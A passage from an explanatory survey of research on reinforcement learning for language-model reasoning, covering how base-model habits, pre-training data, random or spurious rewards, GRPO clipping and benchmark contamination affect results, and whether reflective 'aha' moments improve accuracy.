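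A base model can often do something useful after "wait", but in these tests the researchers wrote that word for it. R1-Zero came to write it unprompted. A model may be able to correct mistakes long before it tends to stop and look for them, and reinforcement learning could be responsible for that tendency.

### One game, two models

To find out how much a base model's habits affect later training, researchers need to compare different starting models under the same reward or change the starting model, rather than only observe a base model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did both in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using the Countdown game from TinyZero. In their example, the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

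Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were each trained for 250 steps with PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct format. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%. Llama reached only about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the models' existing habits explained the gap, and used GPT-4o-mini to count four of them:

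- Verification means checking a result, for example by noting that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high.
- Backtracking means dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target. To reach 75, a player might look for a number that divides it.

(Zeng and colleagues borrowed this list but replaced backward chaining with enumeration.) By this standard, the move from 496 to 492 that Liu and colleagues excluded would probably count as verification, so the two teams' results aren't directly comparable.

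Before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size and still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's gains coincided with more verification and backtracking, while Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same reward, showed little of either throughout. This is strong evidence that a reward for correct answers isn't enough by itself to produce these habits, at least not within 250 steps.

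Qwen's later training also shows a weakness of measuring reflection by counting words. At first the model wrote comments on its attempts, such as that one was too high or too low. Later it left out the comments and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Word counts would show a decline in reflection, although the model was still searching and rejecting what failed.

### Giving Llama the missing habits

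The two models differ in many ways besides these four habits, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to give the habits to Llama. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown problems using only specified behaviours. They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these examples, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

Five sets of examples included backtracking, either alone, with one of the other three habits, or with all of them. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One left the chain of thought empty, and the other filled it with placeholder text as long as real examples. Another set showed all four habits but contained only wrong solutions.

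With backtracking in its examples, Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and matched or beat the original Qwen. With either control set, it stayed at roughly 30–35%, so extra text alone didn't help. Most surprisingly, examples with wrong solutions worked as well as those with correct ones. Llama evidently needed examples of trying something, seeing it fail and trying again, and the reward for correct answers could then improve how it did this.

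Reinforcement learning also seems to have favored some habits over others. When the priming examples included all four, backtracking and verification became more common during training, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But each of the last two survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether training keeps a habit may therefore depend on which others are available.

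The controls are flawed because priming a model with empty or meaningless chains of thought may teach it not to reason, rather than teach it nothing. This appears to have happened with Qwen, which stopped exploring the four behaviours after such priming. A better control would use ordinary step-by-step solutions without checking or backtracking.

In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and made one set rich in the four habits and another with very little of them. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. They then trained one copy of Llama further on each set before applying reinforcement learning to both. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the rich set matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the other improved only a little.

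However, according to the appendix, Gandhi and colleagues told the rewriting model to make sure the habits appeared in the rich set, but not in the other. A large Qwen model may therefore have written some of the checking and backtracking that Llama learned from. The experiment shows that a modest amount of suitable text can prepare a model for this training, but not that ordinary web pages contain enough of it. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections.

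Neither primed version of Llama counts as zero RL, because both were given demonstrations first. Gandhi and colleagues sometimes call the habits necessary, but their results don't establish that. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, Mistral-24B came to verify and backtrack often without any priming. Countdown also depends on trial and error more than most mathematics does.

### Changing what the model has read

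More mathematical pre-training can help too. Liu and colleagues took the same Llama-3.2-3B base model, gave two copies extra training text, and applied the same reinforcement learning to all three versions. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With added mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With added mathematical text, then question-and-answer pairs | 0.1% | 20.7% |

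The version that started with the lowest score finished with the highest. So a base model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning, partly because a model may be able to solve problems but fail to respond properly to a particular prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra text changed how often Llama reflected. The text could have helped by teaching Llama mathematics, making it better at answering questions, or giving it habits like those in the Countdown study.

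*OctoThinker* (2025) takes the same idea further, describing an attempt to make Llama suitable for reinforcement learning through mid-training, which is additional training on selected text after ordinary pre-training. The first stage steadily builds mathematical ability. In the second, developers reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and split the model into several branches that train on different data. New data has more influence while the learning rate is falling, so this stage can be short. The branches are identical until the split, so if they later respond differently to the same reward, the likely cause is the second-stage data.

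For most models, outsiders know too little about the pre-training text to trace a habit back to it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training small models from scratch on public data. The data included general mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The team then trained the models on school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked which format the models used.

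The models quickly settled on one format and largely abandoned the others. Those with 150 million parameters usually settled on TinyGSM's code format within the first pass through the questions, and their accuracy rose fastest during that switch. A model with one billion parameters, trained on the same data, settled on ordinary language instead, although this had been its least common format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to get answers right without code.

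In most runs, reinforcement learning amplified the solution format that had been most accurate at the start, not necessarily the most common one. In one run, a small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's almost exclusively.

Training did not always settle on the most accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data, the model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. But it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its final accuracy was lower. The reward was the same in both runs, so changing the pre-training data was enough to make the result worse.

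These experiments studied the format of solutions, such as code, rather than reflection. The models were tiny by current standards, and each had been trained on many examples of the formats it chose between. But few other studies can trace exactly where a model's style of reasoning came from.

### What a reward can do with a rare habit

A simplified calculation helps to explain why the starting frequency matters. Suppose a model uses some habit in a share $p$ of its responses. It is right with probability $a$ when it uses the habit and $b$ when it doesn't, so its expected reward is $pa+(1-p)b$. If training changes only how often the model uses the habit, basic reinforcement learning moves the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, at a speed proportional to

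$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

If the habit helps, $a$ is larger than $b$, and the habit spreads as long as $p$ isn't zero. But it spreads slowly at first. In arbitrary units of training time, a habit that starts in 10% of responses takes about 13 units to reach half of them, one that starts in 1% takes about 108, and one that starts in 0.1% takes about 1,000.

Actual training is messier than this calculation, because a model can get better at using a habit, which changes $a$, and because GRPO rescales its updates. The exception in *Echo Chamber* also doesn't fit the rule, since the more accurate format lost. Still, the calculation shows how two models could respond very differently to the same reward. Llama may have failed at Countdown because its few attempts at checking didn't help, or because 250 steps weren't enough for a rare habit to spread. Priming would have helped in either case.

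It also shows that the reward can have a large effect even when the base model already reflects, for example by raising the share of responses that contain reflection from 1% to 50%.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Base models may be able to check their answers but still have to learn to do it more often and at the right moment. In Liu and colleagues' February tests, most of the reflective phrases from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer.

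The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, this time with GRPO. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1, and an answer the program couldn't read scored 0. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in time and use the right format, so its responses became shorter. After that it retried more often, and its correct responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues' title casts doubt on the aha moment, but they still credit reinforcement learning with a substantial change, which they describe as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

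*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by asking whether a base model would reason like its trained version if something outside the model controlled when it used each kind of reasoning. Of the nine trained models, four were the Open-Reasoner-Zero models of Hu and colleagues, which were trained with zero RL. Another four were models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, a process called distillation. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

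The team first sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each category, they then found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes it towards that kind of reasoning. With these directions they built a hybrid, which writes each token as follows:

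1. The base model and the trained model both read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
2. If they disagree, the trained model's activations determine which category of reasoning is needed.
3. The hybrid adds the direction for that category to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The trained model therefore decides when to intervene and which kind of reasoning to use, but the base model does the writing. The measure of success is how much of the gap in accuracy between the two models the hybrid closes. These are some of the results on 500 MATH problems:

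| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

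Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the zero-RL models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but its printed scores average about 8% for those four models and 11% when QwQ-32B is included. The difference between the two kinds of training is large either way. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

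This is narrower than their original claim. In the first version of the paper, released in October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues asked why thinking models in general outperform their base models. In the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, they separate the models by training method.

Several controls support the idea that timing matters. The team removed one part of the method at a time, using the two zero-RL models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The full hybrids closed about 77% of the gap on two sets of problems. With randomly chosen categories, this fell to between 20% and 28%. With random directions, the hybrids did worse than the base models. Intervening at random positions made the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model, while the larger one still closed 28% of the gap.

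Venhoff and colleagues also argue that the trained model can't be passing answers to the base model, because the hybrids intervene on only about 5–12% of tokens for the zero-RL pairs. This argument is weaker, because even a few interventions can carry a lot of information. Intervening on 6% of the tokens in a 500-token response means 30 choices, each from as many as 15 categories, which is in principle more than enough to specify an answer. It is hard to see how a few general-purpose directions would convey that answer, but the trained model reads every step and may be contributing some judgement about the problem as well as the timing of the interventions.

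The 76% average also combines quite different results. The hybrids nearly match the two smallest zero-RL models, which had gained the least from training in absolute terms. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, they close only about half the gap on the two sets of MATH problems. The other half could be new skill or a limit of the method. Venhoff and colleagues suggest a similar limit for the distilled models, whose scores may be low partly because the team failed to find the right directions.

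The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on school word problems, while a base model from the same family and less than half its size scored 77.3%. That is odd unless the larger model often failed to finish or to present its answer properly. If so, the hybrid may close part of the gap just by correcting those failures, without any better reasoning.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reaches a compatible result by comparing how a small base model and a stronger reasoning model would continue the same partial answer. About 8% of words account for most of the difference. These words tend to come early, when the model is choosing an approach and is most uncertain about what to write next. These choices may involve more than timing, though, because picking the right approach can be the hardest part of solving a problem.

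All four zero-RL models in the hybrid experiment started from Qwen2.5, the family that reflected most readily in Liu and colleagues' tests, so their base models were the most likely to be able to check and backtrack already. Mistral-24B would be a harder test, because it almost never did either before training. If a hybrid built on it also closed most of the gap, that would be much better evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models when to check and backtrack.

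## Training with wrong, random or very few rewards

If rewarding correct answers causes a model to improve, as claim 3 holds, then corrupting that reward should remove the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on several models in *Spurious Rewards*. One of them, which is widely used in this field, improved almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers.

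### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying the rule for awarding a point. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems.

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
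| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | +13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so the responses that reached them contained mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that a response had to present a readable answer to earn the reward.

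Neither suggestion explains why rewarding answers by coin toss helps. Nor does the fact that most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, because most of the penalised answers are right too, and GRPO makes those less likely. The probability of a reward made little difference. When each response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a point, the model still improved eventually, although about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no rewarded response and so provide no update.

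Among the other models, OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with the correct reward, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with rewards that carried some information about correctness. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. So the experiment supports claim 3 for OLMo but casts doubt on it for Qwen2.5-Math.

Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward mattered more on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME it added 15.3 points, while the format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the correct reward raised the score clearly more than the others, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

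### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues looked for something that all these rewards might be strengthening, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, although it had no way to run any. It wrote a program and then predicted what the program would print. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.)

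With random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to just under 60%, which accounts for about half of the gain. In the team's own breakdown, a similar share of the improvement, 58% averaged over the different rewards, came from problems where the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

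The model might only use code more often on easier problems, so the team also tested the effect of code directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the benefit depends on what a model has learned to do with code. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but did little for the others.

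Code isn't the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python, the format reward no longer raised MATH-500 scores, but the incorrect reward raised them as much as before. They suspect that other useful habits also became more common, such as not repeating text. Only the correct reward made code use rise at first and then gradually fall, as the model became more accurate in ordinary language.

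### How clipping can favour likely text

A coin toss can't prefer Python, so something else in the training must. Shao and colleagues proposed the clip in GRPO's objective, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. With their limit of 20%, the argument goes as follows:

1. A random reward gives each rollout a positive or negative advantage by luck. Averaged over many rollouts, the upward and downward pushes on any token cancel.
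2. Developers usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts. By the later updates, a token's probability has drifted from its value when the model wrote the text.
3. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, the clip switches off further upward pushes from lucky rollouts, but downward pushes from unlucky ones continue. The average push is now downward. After a fall of more than 20%, the opposite happens and the average push is upward.
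4. The limits are proportional to the starting probability. A token that began at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. One that began at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so it never meets the downward push. It still gets the upward one if it falls below 0.68.

Any token whose probability starts above about 0.83 has this protection. Over many updates, text that was already very likely should become more likely, while unlikely text stays near its old probability. For Qwen2.5-Math, the likely text includes Python solutions, which are usually more accurate than its other solutions. A model whose most common approaches are no more accurate than its rare ones would shift toward them in the same way without becoming more accurate.

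The team tested the idea by removing the effect of clipping in three ways, for instance by making only one update per batch so that no drift could occur. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training. Without it, the average stayed about level, and random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some still improved. Clipping may therefore make a lucky drift happen more reliably without being necessary for it.

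In June 2025 Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. By February 2026 they had revised the abstract to present clipping as the explanation and to warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject that explanation. They derive a limit on the clipping effect and argue that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but find that predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ. They base their alternative explanation on the fact that an accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. That explains why random rewards would do less damage to a strong model, but less clearly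 why they would improve it.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and others in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell's team attributed the reported gains from random rewards to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

Two other results limit what clipping can explain. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains from rewarding only format and length, even with clipping disabled. A model can therefore improve without clipping or rewards for correct answers, but this doesn't refute the clipping explanation for gains from random rewards, because format and length rewards carry information. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that when a grader makes systematic mistakes, clipping stabilizes training but doesn't correct the resulting bias.

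### Remembered test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation for Qwen's success: its training data included the test problems. (This is a different team from the one behind *Anti-Length Shift*.) They gave models the first part of a benchmark problem and let them continue, always choosing the most likely next token. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

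The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2% of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This difference is hard to explain without memorisation. DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its own training data, but that does not rule out contamination in experiments on Qwen.

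One of Shao and colleagues' examples of Python reasoning suggests the same thing. The model predicts that a program will print 10.816653826391969, which matches the square root of 117 to 14 decimal places. The model had no calculator, so it probably remembered the number rather than working it out.

To test rewards without this problem, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions from random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those that take 5 or 10 steps to evaluate. With an accurate reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the base model. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model improved slightly on 5-step problems, which the team attributes to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

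For the accurate reward, however, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers instead of the usual 1 or 0, because the answers have long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right. If the answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,596, it earns about half a point. The experiment therefore compares a graded reward with a random one, and doesn't test whether an all-or-nothing correctness reward would have worked on these problems.

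It also doesn't rule out the Python explanation, although Wu and colleagues think contamination is the main cause. Writing a program can help organise a word problem, but the expressions in the new test are already laid out, and the hard part is the arithmetic that a program would normally do. Writing programs could therefore help on MATH-500 but not on the new test, even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

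The clipping and contamination accounts are mostly compatible. Wu and colleagues also use the clipping argument, adding that a memorised answer consists of very likely tokens. On their 10-step problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5 and can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before clipping has any effect, so random rewards do little. Clipping would then explain why likely text becomes more likely, and contamination would explain why that text is so often right. The remaining disagreement is about whether random rewards bring out remembered answers or a general way of working, and both could be true of the same model.

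As further evidence of memorisation, Wu and colleagues show that training with random rewards changed the wording of MATH-500 solutions much less than the wording of solutions to the new arithmetic problems. But this difference could have another cause, because solutions to textbook problems have conventional wording anyway, and changing one number in a calculation can alter every later line. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for the layers that trigger memorised answers. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what needs to be shown.

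### Random rewards on problems nobody has seen

Contamination can't explain every case. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to see when in its development this became possible. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards did little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still did little. Once mid-training on selected, task-focused text began, some runs with random rewards improved a great deal.

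In their most informative experiment, the team took one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each wrote a set of responses, the team assigned random rewards, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets. There were 16 runs of each combination:

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
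|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same text and rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for that difference by itself, because the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints.

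In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from the questions, since they contained no problems to solve. Practice at responding to the instruction, perhaps including its answer format, seems to have made the model's existing skills easier to use.

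The highest scores can mislead because they come from the luckiest runs. Picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy requires the correct answers, which random rewards are meant to exclude. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach by its expected performance, so by their standard the averages are the relevant figures. The average gain of 13.7 points is still substantial. The variation between runs may also help explain why research teams disagree about random rewards, and why Shao and colleagues saw no such benefit in OLMo, though they used a different test.

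### One problem, or the model's own confidence

These results affect how to interpret other experiments that use very little feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained models on a single problem with a correct answer. Shao and colleagues, including Wang, repeated this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, almost as much as with the full training set.

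One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of this gain must come from skills it already had. The result also doesn't show that the correct answer to that problem mattered, since training on many problems with rewards decided by coin toss added 21.4 points. A fair comparison would use the same single problem with random rewards. On models from other families, one-example training often gave no improvement. Training details matter even within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in Shao and colleagues' version, while Wang and colleagues' released model scored 71.2%. Wang and colleagues' training included an extra term related to the variety of the model's output, which Shao and colleagues left out.

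Other methods use no reference answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues reward a model for being confident in its own output. This can work when the model's most common answer is already right. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and many different wrong answers in the rest, making it more confident in its most common answer will raise its accuracy. The same training will lower accuracy if the most common answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues report that such methods produce large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that don't carry over to Llama or OLMo, the same pattern as with random rewards.

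RLSP (Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play) adds a reward for exploration, separate from the reward for correctness. A model trained this way might try alternatives because they help it solve problems or because trying them earns the exploration reward. RLSP may be a good way to produce reflection, but because it doesn't train on outcome rewards alone, reflection in its models is not evidence for claim 3.

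### What a control needs

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including runs with spurious rewards as controls and testing more than one model family. Assigning rewards by coin toss is an imperfect control because it also changes how many responses in each group get a point, and so the size of the updates. Shuffling the real rewards within each group would be a better control. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, four responses chosen at random would get the advantage of +1.73. This would remove only the link between reward and correctness, since the updates would still come from the same questions and have the same sizes.

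A second control should reward format alone, since learning to box an answer and stop can raise scores a lot. Both controls should use the same starting model, questions, prompt, length limit and number of steps as the main run. Each should also be run with several seeds and the results averaged, because chance affects them so much. The final test should use problems written after the model's training data cutoff.

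Trained models should also be compared with the base model under its best prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already got when given the question alone, without a chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised evaluations. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

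Few of the earlier claims about reflection meet these conditions. DeepSeek ran no control for R1-Zero. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reported the acceleration, and *Ring-Zero* the five behaviours, without a comparison run on corrupted rewards. Gandhi and colleagues varied the starting model and its habits but kept the reward the same. The experiments with random rewards measured accuracy and the use of code, but not how often models checked their work or backtracked.

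The clipping account makes one earlier result look stronger. If random rewards mainly amplify behavior that is already common, they shouldn't make a rare behavior common. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, verification and backtracking in Mistral-24B went from almost no responses to about half, which is hard to explain as amplification of text the model was already likely to write. Repeating that run with shuffled rewards would directly test whether rewarding correct answers produced these behaviors.

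## Whether the reflective passages improve the answers

Even if rewarding correct answers taught Mistral-24B to check its work, claim 4 could still be false, because the checks might not improve its accuracy. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million responses and found that when a model changed course partway through, its answer was usually less likely to be right. They conclude that these changes are symptoms of instability, not a way for the model to correct itself. But if models change course mainly when they are already failing, the results would look much the same even if the changes helped.

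### A definition with three conditions

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an aha moment for one problem at one checkpoint in training. It has to meet three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model nearly always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, its responses to the problem rarely contained a shift in reasoning.
3. At the current checkpoint, responses that contain a shift are right more often than its responses as a whole.

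A shift needs both a cue, such as "wait" or "hold on", and a real change of plan. A program searches for the cues, and GPT-4o then judges whether the model rejected an earlier idea, resolved a contradiction or switched methods after the cue. Doubtful cases count as no shift. On a sample of 20 responses, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time, so the category is hard to apply. It is also narrower than reflection, because it excludes checks that confirm the answer, which Zeng and colleagues would have counted as verification.

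One of the printed examples asks for the smallest value of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d, where the four numbers are positive and add up to 1. The model's first approach gives infinity. It writes that this doesn't yield a finite minimum, tries a standard inequality instead, and gets 64, which is correct. This is the kind of shift a reader might expect from DeepSeek's excerpt. But the model wrote only eight responses to each problem at each checkpoint and temperature. Here, only one of the eight contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one, so whether the third condition held depended on a single response.

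According to the paper, 1.79% of responses met the formal definition, and even that looks too high. An event can meet the third condition only if at least one of its responses is correct. Each event has at most eight responses, so at least 12.5% of the responses should be correct. But in mathematics, at most 2.5% of the main model's flagged responses were correct. The count probably includes cases that met only the first two conditions.

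### What the million responses contain

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of three tasks. One was mathematics, with MATH-500 as the test. Another was cryptic crossword clues, where the obvious reading hides some wordplay. The third was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics for 500 steps. These are the results over all checkpoints and temperatures:

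| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

A shift appeared in 6.3% of responses. Most of those came from Rush Hour, and without that task the share is about 2.8%. Shifts didn't become more common as training went on. In mathematics, responses with a shift were less accurate at every temperature. Crosswords were an exception at low temperatures, but at the highest temperature responses with a shift were less accurate there too.

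### Why lower accuracy need not mean harm

Suppose a model answers 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and reflects more often on the hard ones:

| Questions | Reflects | Of these, right | Doesn't reflect | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 20 | 19 (95%) | 180 | 162 (90%) |
| 200 hard | 120 | 36 (30%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All 400 | 140 | 55 (39%) | 260 | 178 (68%) |

Responses with reflection are more accurate than those without it, by 5 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. Over all 400 questions combined, however, they are 29 points less accurate, because most of them are attempts at hard questions.

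Similarly, the mix of tasks accounts for about 11 points of the 14-point accuracy gap in the pooled results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its shifted responses were right 2.6% of the time, against 16.4% for the others. But about 83% of the shifted responses were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. If shifted responses had been as accurate as the others on each task, they would still have been right only about 5.2% of the time overall.

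D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also compare responses to the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. In mathematics, the main model's gap shrinks from 18.4 points to 8.3. The advantage for shifted crossword responses shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing responses to the same problem still doesn't show whether reconsidering helps, because a model may reconsider only after it has made a mistake. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to one problem. In 80 of them it makes no early mistake and never reconsiders, and 76 of these are right. In the other 20 it makes a mistake, notices it and reconsiders, and 5 of these are right. The responses in which it reconsiders are 70 percentage points less accurate than the rest. But all 20 would have been wrong if it hadn't reconsidered, so reconsidering raised the number of right answers from 76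 to 81. Observation alone can't distinguish this case from one in which reconsidering lowers accuracy.

In the mathematics results, these models' answers were less likely to be correct when a "wait" appeared in the middle of the solution. A user who sees one therefore has reason to trust the answer less, whether or not the reflection helped.

### Little training and little room

The study provides less evidence about what reinforcement learning can produce, because training changed these models only slightly. The main model's score rose from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, from 7.7% to 10.0% on crosswords, and from zero to 0.01% on Rush Hour. The larger models gained 4.8 and 8.2 points in mathematics. R1-Zero, by comparison, gained more than 60 points on the AIME over 10,400 steps. If useful reflection develops only when a model improves a lot, it would not have appeared in these runs.

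The models also had little room to reconsider. Responses stopped at 750 tokens in mathematics and at about 300 in the other two tasks, and the mathematics prompt stated the limit and included an instruction to be concise. A model that has used 600 tokens on a failed approach can't do much with the remaining 150, so changing course could hurt the result even when it is the right decision.

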